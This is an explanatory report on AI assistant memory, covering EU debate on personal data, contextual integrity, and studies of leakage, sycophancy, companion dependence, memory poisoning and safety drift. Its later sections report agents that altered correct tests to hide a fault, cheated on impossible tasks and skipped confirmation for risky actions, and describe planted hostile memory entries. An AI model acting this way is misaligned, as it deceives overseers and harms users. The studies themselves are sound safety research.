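All these rights apply only to personal data, and the EU is debating what counts as personal. The debate starts from the CJEU's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each carried a random code, and only the Board could match codes to names.

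The CJEU held that a personal opinion is inherently closely linked to the person who expresses it, so the comments related to the people who wrote them. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) calls the court's approach to identification relative. The same coded comment can be personal data for the Board, which has the key, but not for Deloitte, provided Deloitte cannot undo the coding or identify the writers by other means. The Board still had to judge its duty to inform people from its own position, not Deloitte's. The case then went back to a lower court, where both sides withdrew it (Digital Watch, *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*), but the CJEU's interpretation of the law remains.

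Suppose an AI company stores users' memories with an outside database firm under random codes. The memories are still personal data for the AI company, which can match the codes to accounts, so Ana keeps the same rights against it. The database firm could argue that it holds no personal data. That argument is stronger for a coded opinion about a bank's valuation than for stored memories, because a memory such as "has epilepsy, applied to drive for the city, friend called Ben" may identify someone in a small town even if the firm can't match the code to an account.

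In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else could. Under a passage of the proposal in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), if an organisation passes data to a third party that can identify people, the data become personal "only for" that third party. This goes further than the CJEU's Banco Popular judgment, which said that the data are then also personal, indirectly, for the organisation that passes them on.

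In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities objected to the Commission's proposed change to the GDPR definition of personal data. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they wanted a definition that states what personal data are, and warned that defining what is not personal would increase legal uncertainty. In comments from March 2026, Austria welcomed keeping the current definition, while Sweden wanted to continue work on a new one. Most delegations agreed with Austria, and a later note from the Council of the EU left out the Commission's change.

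The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its agreed position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the practice of replacing names with codes. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start once Parliament has agreed its own position. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members drafting Parliament's position, has also said that the reform should leave the definition alone, according to Tar (2026) in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*.

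Supporters of the Commission's version think this wastes the reform. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that the Council is cutting the binding text and expanding the explanatory passages, which leaves interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings prompted the reform. He has a point about certainty, since companies would still have to work out from case law when coded data stop being personal. But the Commission's wording would also cause disputes over what each company in a chain can reasonably find out, which would matter most to suppliers that store or process memories for others.

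For an assistant that Ana signs into, neither version changes much, because the company knows whose account the guess belongs to. Another part of the Omnibus could affect her more. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests that people make for reasons other than protecting their data. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal as a whole would weaken employees' data rights, and mentions Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights at work. If Ana requested her file to contest a rejected job application, the city might refuse on the grounds that this was an employment dispute, even though the file would contain the guess that led to her rejection.

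## When is it wrong to use what a system remembers?

A company can have Ana's consent to store the note "Takes medicine for epilepsy", keep the note accurate and delete it when she asks, and still misuse it. Her assistant should mention the epilepsy when she asks about a new medicine, but most people would object if it did so in a letter to an employer.

The best-known theory of this difference is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, and developed in her 2009 book, *Privacy in Context*. She distinguishes privacy from secrecy, because people have to share information to get anything done. In her account, each social setting, such as a clinic, a workplace or a family, has norms about who may pass on what to whom. Whether a flow of information violates privacy depends on whether it breaks those norms.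 A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's seizure, for example, but not the patient's boss.

### The five parts of a flow

The theory describes every flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which the information is shared. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle. For example, the recipient may have promised confidentiality, or a law may compel disclosure. "Health information is private" is not a norm in this sense, because it specifies only the type of information.

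Here are Ana's question from Monday and two things the assistant might do with it on Friday, when she asks for help with the delivery job.

| | Monday: Ana asks about the hay fever tablet | Friday: the assistant warns Ana about driving | Friday: the assistant's cover letter mentions epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana | The assistant | The assistant, in Ana's name |
| Recipient | The assistant and the company that runs it | Ana | The employer |
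| Subject | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Type | Health | Health, plus a guess about her fitness to drive | Health |
| Terms | To find out whether two medicines are safe together | To comment on her choice of job, unasked | To support an application, without asking her |

In the cover letter, the sender, the recipient and the terms have all changed, and the change of recipient causes most of the harm. Under norms much older than AI, applicants normally choose what to tell an employer about their health, though an employer who hires drivers may have good reason to ask about seizures at a later stage. A letter that includes this information takes that choice away from Ana unless she notices the sentence in the draft and deletes it.

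The warning is harder to judge. It goes to Ana, who already knows she has epilepsy, so nobody has learned anything about her. But she mentioned her medicine for one reason and the assistant used that information for another. The assistant also went from a medicine she takes to a guess about what she can do. Some people would be grateful for the warning and others would find it intrusive.

The assistant could also steer Ana towards office jobs without mentioning epilepsy. Contextual integrity is a poor fit for this case because no information about her goes to anyone. The harm is in the advice, which she can't question if she doesn't know what it is based on. Running the request with and without the note would reveal the note's effect, so a functional definition of memory is more useful here than a theory of information flows.

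### One note, several tasks

A functional definition of memory establishes whether a remark made on Monday can affect an answer given on Friday. Contextual integrity adds a judgement about whether each use is appropriate, which depends on both the fact and the task. Suppose Ana's assistant has stored three facts, and she asks it to write three messages.

| Stored fact | To a pharmacist, about a new tablet | To an employer, about a driving job | To a caterer, about dinner with Ben |
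|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes medicine for epilepsy | Include | Leave out | Leave out |
| Ana has a full driving licence | Leave out | Include | Leave out |
| Ben is allergic to peanuts | Leave out | Leave out | Include |

Each fact belongs in only one of the three messages, so no list of forbidden facts could get all nine cells right. By default, Anthropic does not save health topics in Claude's memory, which keeps the epilepsy out of the letter to the employer but also out of the message to the pharmacist.

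The software saves the note before anyone knows what Ana will want on Friday, so the decision about whether to use it has to come when the software reads the note, in the model, or in a check on the answer. The GDPR's purpose limitation also depends on later use, but under contextual integrity, who receives the information matters equally.

People like Ana used to get much of this protection without thinking about it, because their pharmacies, banks and employers each kept their own records. Miranda Bogen and Ruchika Joshi argued in MIT Technology Review in 2026 that AI assistants merge information from such separate settings into one repository. Google's personalisation and memory tools for Gemini connect across Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, according to the think tank ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026). New America's *AI Agents and Memory* says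 that privacy frameworks that assume each app keeps its own data no longer fit well.

A merged store is not wrong in itself. A good secretary may know about the boss's medical appointments, salary and divorce and still write a discreet letter. But once everything is in one place, discretion depends on the software judging correctly every time.

### How often models misjudge it

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by researchers at Meta that appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, tests that judgement. It uses ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each about areas such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. It also includes 49 tasks, each with a recipient, such as asking a bank's loan officer for a personal loan.

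The researchers needed a label for every pair of fact and task, too many to collect from people, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5. The model judged whether each fact was necessary or inappropriate for the task, ten times in each of three roles: a privacy fundamentalist, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned. The roles came from Alan Westin's surveys of attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept a label only when all three roles agreed. On average, a task had about 7 facts to share, 84 to withhold and 56 with no label.

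Each tested model received all of a person's facts and wrote the message for every task five times. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked which facts the messages revealed. The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that the model included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
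|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69.1% is the share of facts that leaked at least once, not the share of messages that leaked something. The average fact was off limits in about 26 of a person's 46 or so tasks, so with five attempts at each task it had about 130 chances to leak. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a 1% chance each time gives a 73% chance of at least one leak. A model could therefore handle each fact correctly 99 times out of 100 and still score as badly as Qwen-3 32B. A 1% chance per fact is still a concern because each message has 84 facts to withhold, which means nearly one leaked fact per message on average.

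The leaks build up with use. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% when the model wrote every message five times. Repeating the same request produced different leaks, so Ana couldn't conclude from one discreet letter that the next would be too.

Many of the mistakes were in choosing which details to share. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included about 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also about 14% of those it should have left out. Other mistakes are hard to explain. One message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500, and another message gave an employer's benefits coordinator a divorce case number.

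Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that lower violation rates often come with less completeness. Their comparison between models supports this only weakly, since GPT-5 did better than o3, Llama, Gemini and Mistral on both scores. The trade-off is clearer within GPT-5, which revealed less of everything, including what the recipient needed, when given stricter privacy instructions. More encouragingly, a version of Qwen-3 that reasons before answering had fewer violations with almost no loss of completeness. *CI-Work*, a benchmark that simulates office workflows, found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%, and there too the more useful agents often leaked more.

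The models in the CIMemories table date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better. The test also gave them every stored fact at once, whereas current assistants select what to read. Selection should help, because a fact left out of the model's input can't end up in the letter. When the researchers kept the necessary facts constant and added more facts that the model should withhold, violations rose steadily while completeness stayed the same.

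An assistant can carry preferences, as well as facts, into the wrong setting. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models hold back remembered preferences when they don't belong in a message to a third party. If Ana has told her assistant that she likes jokes, it might well include one in a message to Ben, but it should not include one in a letter to her landlord about unpaid rent.

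### Training that weakens discretion

A model that makes these judgements well can lose the ability through further training that looks harmless. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five OpenAI models and the open model Llama 3 8B. Their main experiment used 3,000 requests to an office assistant, such as to schedule a meeting or find a document. They wrote two equally effective answers to each request. In one, the assistant asked before it looked through emails, files or logs, while in the other it decided for itself what was relevant and used it. Neither set of answers contained an explicit privacy violation.

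They then tested the models in settings outside the office, using PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which a model must choose whether to disclose something. The table gives how far each model's accuracy fell, relative to its accuracy before fine-tuning. A relative fall of 70% would take a model from 90% accuracy to 27%.

| Training data | Relative fall in PrivacyLens accuracy |
|---|---|
| Office assistant that uses information without asking | 70.2% on average |
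| Office assistant that asks first | Under 1.5% |
| Conversations about emotional situations | 24.3% and 20.4% (two models) |
| Customer support chats | 17.1% and 18.9% (two models) |
| School maths problems | 1.7% |

The first dataset was not quite harmless, because its answers trained the models to use any information they could reach, a habit that PrivacyLens penalises. Surprisingly, the models carried this habit from office tasks into unrelated situations. The emotional conversations are better evidence of accidental damage, because they rewarded attentiveness and had nothing to do with searching private files.

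The effect on stored memories was much smaller. On CIMemories, the models that had learned not to ask lost 15% of their accuracy on average. That still matters to a company that fine-tunes an assistant with a memory, partly because the usual tests would miss it. After training on emotional conversations or customer support, the models' scores on AgentHarm, a test of how agents respond to malicious tasks, changed by no more than 2%, and their general knowledge held steady or improved. If the city fine-tunes a model on its own friendly replies to residents, it can no longer rely much on the developer's original privacy results and should run the privacy tests again.

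### Sorting the store and checking the audience

The software around the model can do part of this work. Many assistants insert memories as one plain list, which puts Ana's epilepsy next to her job history. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues kept the same memories but had a language model sort them under headings such as "Health", "Employment" and "Schedule". They tested seven models on *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for failures that long-term memory causes.

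With the plain list, memories from an unrelated part of life affected 56.2% of the answers in the leakage test. The best version, which let the sorting model add its own headings, cut this by 8.8 percentage points on average and made the models slightly better at using relevant memories. Leaving out every memory whose similarity to the question fell below a threshold cut leakage much further, to 24.4%, but the models then failed to use relevant memories 71.3% of the time, up from 23.3%.

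Headings are easy to add and seem worth having, but they leave most of the leakage in place. They work worst when a memory belongs under two headings, as Ana's does. Her epilepsy is a health matter that also bears on a driving job, so a model could reasonably carry it from one heading to the other. The test used at most about 16 memories per question, while a real store may hold hundreds.

A stricter approach decides what the model may read according to who is present. In Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, each memory carries the list of people who were in the conversation where the software recorded it. If *V* is the set of people in the current conversation and Aud(*m*) is the list attached to memory *m*, the software may insert *m* only if

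*V* ⊆ Aud(*m*),

meaning that everyone now present was also there when the system learned it. Ana's assistant could use the dinner plans that she and Ben discussed whenever the two of them talk to it. It could not use her epilepsy note in front of Ben, because only Ana was there on Monday. If the software can't tell who is present, it inserts only public information.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) extends the rule to summaries. If a summary draws on several conversations and the software can't split it up, it is available only to people who took part in all of them. No forbidden fact reached the model's input in 79 synthetic scenarios, and none of 200,000 inputs from 10,000 generated group histories contained a forbidden item. A search without the rule put forbidden items into 82% of its inputs. These results show that the software applied the rule correctly, but they are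 not evidence that the rule matches people's norms. The system also still has to identify the people present correctly.

The rule would not protect Ana on Friday. She is alone with the assistant when she asks for the cover letter, so the rule lets it use everything she has told it. The employer becomes involved only when she sends the letter. If the software counted the employer as present from the start, it would exclude the epilepsy note, but also her work history, because she described that in private too. She would then have to release the work history to the employer explicitly, which Liu's second design lets her do item by item. That is reasonable for a job application but tedious for everyday messages.

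### When the company is selling something

An assistant can break the norms of Monday's conversation without writing to anyone on Ana's behalf. On 1 October, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony, warned of the privacy risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reported in August that Meta, Google and OpenAI were exploring advertising on their chatbots.

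Personalised advertising changes at least the terms, because Ana gave the information to get an answer and the company uses it to sell something. It can also change the recipient. The company may pass details to an advertiser directly, or it may reveal them by choosing who sees an advert. If it shows an advert only to people whose chats mention epilepsy, the advertiser can infer that anyone who clicks probably has the condition. The subject and the type of information stay the same, so a rule based only on what the company stores would miss these changes.

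The regional court in Cologne ruled on a similar change of terms on 17 September 2026. The case concerned My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat, the photo and messaging app for people aged 13 and over. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*, the app showed users a notice before first use that My AI could use what they told it to personalise their experience, including adverts, and they had to press "Okay". Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued. According to Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, the court held that the company may not process sensitive data from chats without explicit consent, even when users volunteer it. Someone who presses "Okay" on a general notice has not agreed to every later use of what they confide in a chatbot.

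Chats can also reach outsiders through the ordinary workings of a website. A study by the IMDEA Networks Institute examined nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. KREMER LEGAL's *Wer liest bei KI-Chatbots mit?* (2026) reports that on three of the nine websites, automatically generated summaries of chats reached third parties. The summary of Ana's chat might read "Epilepsy medicine and hay fever". The assistant never reads the third party's copy, so that copy is not memory under a functional definition. The flow still violates contextual integrity, because Ana didn't choose the recipient and probably doesn't know it exists.

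Bogen told Axios that the more information a system has about someone, the more naturally it can ask for further private details, and that companies will find it hard to resist profiting from that information.

### Whose norms?

Contextual integrity depends on existing norms, and people have had only a few years to form any about AI assistants. If Ana's assistant is like a pharmacist, it should use her remark about medicine only for her care. If it is like a notebook, she may expect everything she has put in it to be available for any purpose. A friend who knew about her epilepsy would probably mention it when she talked about a driving job, and she might be annoyed if the friend didn't. Whether the assistant should give the same warning depends on which comparison fits. Supporters of personalisation such as ITIF think it gives consumers more choice, while critics consider it surveillance,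 and a company that has to ship a product will settle the question when it chooses the defaults.

The objection is weaker when the information goes to someone in a familiar role. People already have firm views about what employers, landlords and insurers should learn, and those views don't depend on whether a person or a program shares the information. The views do differ between countries, so an assistant can't use one set of norms everywhere. In some places, for example, job applicants routinely state their age and marital status, which would seem odd in others.

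In her book, Nissenbaum allows that a new practice that breaks an established norm can still be justified if it serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. A company could make that argument for the driving warning by showing that it prevents accidents or helps people find suitable work. Pointing out that many users left the feature switched on would not be enough.

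CIMemories uses GPT-5's judgements in place of society's to label which disclosures are violations. Mireshghallah and colleagues justify this with earlier research in which language models mostly agreed with people about what is private or were more cautious, and they acknowledge that people often disagree with one another. If GPT-5 is more cautious than most people, some of the labelled violations are disclosures that people would accept. One of the paper's examples is a message that tells a landlord about a tenant's suspended nursing licence. A tenant asking for lower rent because she has lost her income might well choose to mention the suspension.

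GPT-5 was also one of the models under test, so it was scored against its own labels. Requiring the three roles to agree helps guard against marginal labels, but one model played all three, so they can share the same errors. The requirement also removed about 38% of the pairs of fact and task, so the published rates cover the clearer cases and omit many that people would disagree about.

Labels that researchers write themselves have a similar weakness. Hannoon and colleagues chose eleven areas of life as their basic headings and note that a different set could change the results. Researchers could check such choices against public opinion by showing people short invented stories and changing one of the five parts at a time. With four recipients (a pharmacist, an employer, an advertiser and Ana herself) and three sets of terms, one story about epilepsy medicine has 12 versions, few enough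 to test on a large sample of people.

If nearly everyone agrees, a company could build the answer into its assistant, and testers could check that the assistant follows it. If people disagree, as they might about the driving warning, the assistant could ask Ana before using the note. In the office experiment, assistants solved the tasks equally well whether or not they asked first, but the researchers did not measure how many such questions people would tolerate.

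## Which safety risks depend on memory?

Memory can change how an assistant behaves without revealing personal information. An assistant may agree with a user too readily, become something the user relies on every night, act on false information that someone planted, or stop making a check it used to make. Each risk requires something to last from one session to the next, but what has to last differs from risk to risk.

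| Risk | What has to persist | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undue agreement | The user's beliefs, or how they like to be treated | "Ana is convinced that generic medicines are weaker." |
| Emotional dependence | A sense of a continuing relationship | Three months of nightly chats with one character |
| A corrupted store | A false or hostile entry | "The city no longer accepts certificates from Northside Clinic." |
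| Behaviour that tests missed | A habit or permission that the agent wrote down | "When a test fails, update the test." |

### Agreeing with the user

*PersistBench* contains 500 cases, each with a question and some invented memories about the person asking. Of these, 200 test sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. Their memories include a belief or self-description that should not affect the answer. If Ana's store holds the first example in the table and she asks whether generics work as well as branded medicines, a model fails by shifting its answer towards her belief. Another 200 cases test cross-topic leakage, in which memories from one part of life distort an answer about another. The last 100 can't be answered well without the memories, so a model can't score well by ignoring the store.

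The researchers tested 18 models. These are the failure rates for five of them.

| Model | Cross-topic leakage | Sycophancy | Failed to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning version) | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

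The 98% figure doesn't measure how often assistants flatter people in conversation. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also made other models fail. They also counted a case as a failure if any of three answers failed. A model with a leakage score of 53% would fail in roughly 22% to 53% of single answers, depending on how evenly the failures were spread across cases. For a sycophancy score of 97.8%, the range is 72% to 98%, which is still most answers.

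The memories seem to cause both the leakage and the sycophancy. Randomly swapping memories between cases cut leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, and switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy. Using a second model to choose which memories to pass on cut leakage from 50% to 31% but left sycophancy almost unchanged. This is probably because a belief about generics is relevant to a question about generics, so a filter for relevance lets it through.

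Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversations from 38 students at American colleges. Over two weeks, the students sent their everyday questions to a chatbot set up for the study, about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a short memory profile that software had condensed from that history.

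| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

A profile holds less information than the chats it came from, yet it increased sycophancy much more in three models. Jain and colleagues suspect this happened because the instruction that came with the profile asked the model to personalise its answer. If they are right, a company could reduce the problem by rewording that instruction, without deleting anything. Some of the increase also had nothing to do with the students, since unrelated conversations about factual topics raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout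 and 9 points in Gemini.

In a second experiment, students rated how closely a model's explanations of political topics matched their own views. Chat history alone made no significant difference. The match improved only when the model had accurately inferred a student's politics, so this effect does depend on information about the person. When the inference was very accurate, ratings rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

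Both studies compared models with and without memory, but neither measured whether agreement keeps growing as a memory store fills up over months. GPT-5.1's results suggest that memory doesn't inevitably increase agreement.

Stored notes can bias a model's judgment even when they contain no opinion. For *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues wrote messages in which a user described a painful event, such as losing a job, and asked for kindness instead of advice. The models saved their own notes. In a new session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems in 55% of pairs when the user had supposedly written it, up from 21% without memory. Notes about users who had suffered from careless praise had the opposite effect, and Claude Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. A test that measured only flattery would count these false criticisms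 as an improvement.

### Depending on a companion

OpenAI treats emotional reliance on AI as a separate safety area, alongside self-harm and psychosis, in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. The evidence on how reliance develops is mixed. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, found that people often expressed dependence after confiding a problem and receiving support. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

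Companions also help some people. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a review of earlier work, describes a group of users whom researchers named "satisfied dependents". They reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. It also cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, when people tried to say goodbye.

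None of these findings isolates the effect of memory. A manipulative goodbye works in a first conversation, and the word games presumably stored nothing about their players. The missing experiment would randomly assign adults to use the same companion with or without memory and follow them for several months.

The case for New York's limits on chatbots for minors therefore rests more on reasoning than on measured effects of memory. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) is a fact sheet from a children's advocacy group that backed the bill. It argues that constant availability, emotional mirroring and persistent validation speed up attachment, which can then displace real relationships. It lists retaining user data among the features that simulate companionship. It also describes children who start with schoolwork, move on to personal topics and come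 to treat the answers as advice from a trusted friend.

Memory could plausibly make that last step easier. A chatbot that helped Ana with fractions on Monday and asks on Friday how her parents are getting on may seem to know her. Senator Kristen Gonzalez's announcement introducing the bill, on the New York State Senate's website, named storing and using data about a user's well-being as an unsafe feature. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) lists "building emotional dependency" among the features that the signed law prohibits. The law bans features that its supporters expect to cause dependence, but no clause uses Xinhua's wording.

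Forgetting can do harm too. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes users of the companion app Replika who felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. A 16-year-old who is attached to a chatbot might react the same way if it suddenly stopped recalling her troubles.

The more serious objection concerns people in danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request may look harmless unless the system connects it with warning signs in an earlier chat. OpenAI therefore uses a specially trained model to write "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

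In OpenAI's tests across separate conversations, the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 60% to 83%. The cases were also deliberately difficult. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes. A mistaken note about someone's state of mind could lead ChatGPT to treat an ordinary question with suspicion.

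OpenAI distinguishes these notes from long-term memory, but they are memory under a functional definition. They also show that a chatbot can detect a continuing crisis without recalling a user's friends, hobbies or favourite jokes. A rule could therefore limit the memories that encourage attachment and still allow a brief, short-lived safety note. New York's twelve-hour clause does not distinguish between these two kinds of memory.

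### False and hostile entries

A memory store can be wrong because the software made a mistake, as in the case of the invented diabetes drug, or because someone deliberately planted false information in it. Agents read emails, web pages and documents by people they have no reason to trust. If a false statement from one of these reaches the store, the agent may treat it as fact weeks later. Security researchers call this kind of attack memory poisoning.

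*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases. With a clean memory store, the models answered correctly 91% to 97% of the time. With a corrupted store and no defences, they gave the corrupted answer in 55% to 67% of cases. GPT-5 had the highest rate and the older GPT-4o the lowest, so greater ability did not protect a model.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked a single hostile item through an agent's memory store. The agent encountered the item once, in material it read during normal work, and then continued with ordinary tasks. They measured each stage separately for five memory systems.

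| Memory system | Stored the item | Retrieved it, share of later tasks | Acted on it, share of later tasks | Runs with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

Four of the systems stored the item almost every time, so most of the difference between them came from the reading stage. Graphiti and A-MEM would look equally exposed to an inspector who checked only the stores, although A-MEM's agent acted on the item in nearly three times as many tasks. When the researchers tailored the item to each system, the share of affected runs rose to between 30% and 71%. Rates fell when the store already held dozens of harmless conversations. One system then showed no effect, but another still had an affected task in 45% of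 runs.

Deleting the original entry may not end the problem. Agents sometimes copied the hostile content into new notes as they worked, and in every system, between 1% and 8% of later retrievals brought back only the copies. To clean up a store, a company therefore needs to know which entries came from which, or be able to restore an earlier version.

Many defences screen entries before the software saves them. Gao and colleagues found that this works fairly well against obviously harmful entries, but fails much more often when each entry looks harmless and causes damage only in combination with others or in a particular later situation. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences against hostile instructions in ordinary inputs only partly cover memory. It also found that writing and retrieving a lot makes agents better at long tasks but exposes them to more of these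 attacks. Entries should be checked again when the agent reads them, and a person should confirm any action that would be hard to undo.

### Tested without memory, used with it

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Remembering More, Risking More* that safety tests usually examine whether an agent handles a single scenario safely. A working agent may use one memory store for thousands of unrelated tasks. They investigated whether ordinary use, with no attacker, makes an agent less safe.

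Their first attempt shows why this is hard to measure. They ran an email assistant through an Enron employee's mailbox from before the company collapsed, and its violations rose over time. Violations also rose for an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

They then built stores from the first 200 interactions, the first 400 and so on, and put the same 40 requests to the assistant with and without each store. They counted a violation only if the answer without memory was safe and the harmful content came from the store. With simulated records from a medical practice and a university office, the violation rate reached 30% to 50% for several memory designs. It mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that favoured recent messages. Shuffling the earlier interactions changed the results for some designs, but the rate still rose as the store grew, so the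 amount of stored material mattered more than its order. The requests had already caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a real office would see a violation.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict violations from what the software had retrieved, before the model wrote anything. It caught 97% of violations in the medical test and 98% in the university test. Judging from its other scores, nearly half of its warnings in the medical test were false alarms, as were more than half in the university test.

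In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, agents picked up unsafe habits from reasonable requests. A user asked an agent to do a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent saved a note, and in a later session it faced a simulated high-stakes request with a warning sign that it would find if it looked. Other agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. They then encountered correct tests that had caught a real fault.

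| What the researchers counted | Model | No memory | With the agent's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on a risky coding request without asking | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 81% |
| Acted on a risky coding request without asking | Claude Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 49% |
| Changed a correct test so that it missed the fault | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 82% |
| Cheated on impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
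| Cheated on impossible coding tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

In one of the cases with a real fault, a permission check gave administrator rights to any unknown role. Across five models, agents with notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 attempts, and agents without notes hid it in none of 15.

The impossible tasks come from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Without memory, four of the models cheated at nearly the same rate, between 28% and 30%. Their own notes raised the rate by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5, 19 for Opus 4.7 and 45 for Opus 4.8. A buyer who compared the four on scores without memory would see almost no difference.

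Reviewers rated 93% of 599 notes the agents wrote about confirmation as broader than the user's original instruction. An agent that exactly follows the note "no need to confirm when deleting old files" will skip confirmation only for those deletions, but one that follows "do not ask for confirmation" will skip it everywhere. Better notes would help but would not be enough, because even full transcripts of the original sessions raised unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The breadth of a note also did not consistently predict how the agent behaved, so an inspector has to run the agent as well as read its notes.

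Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures and tested mostly Claude models, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. But they show that a model that tests as safe without memory can be far less safe with it.

Outside testers often can't check whether a risk depends on a commercial assistant's memory. Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles because companies don't offer their memory features through the interface that developers and researchers use. Tests run through that interface therefore leave out the product's memory. OpenAI did test safety summaries across separate conversations, but only for self-harm and harm to others.

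### Records that say nothing about anyone

Undue agreement and dependence mostly involve information about the user, so data protection law covers the records even if it doesn't prevent the harm. The other two risks often involve no personal data. For example, the entry "The city no longer accepts certificates from Northside Clinic" describes a rule and names no patient. If it is false and the permit agent acts on it, Ana and every other patient of that clinic will have their applications rejected, and none of them could find the entry by asking for their own data.

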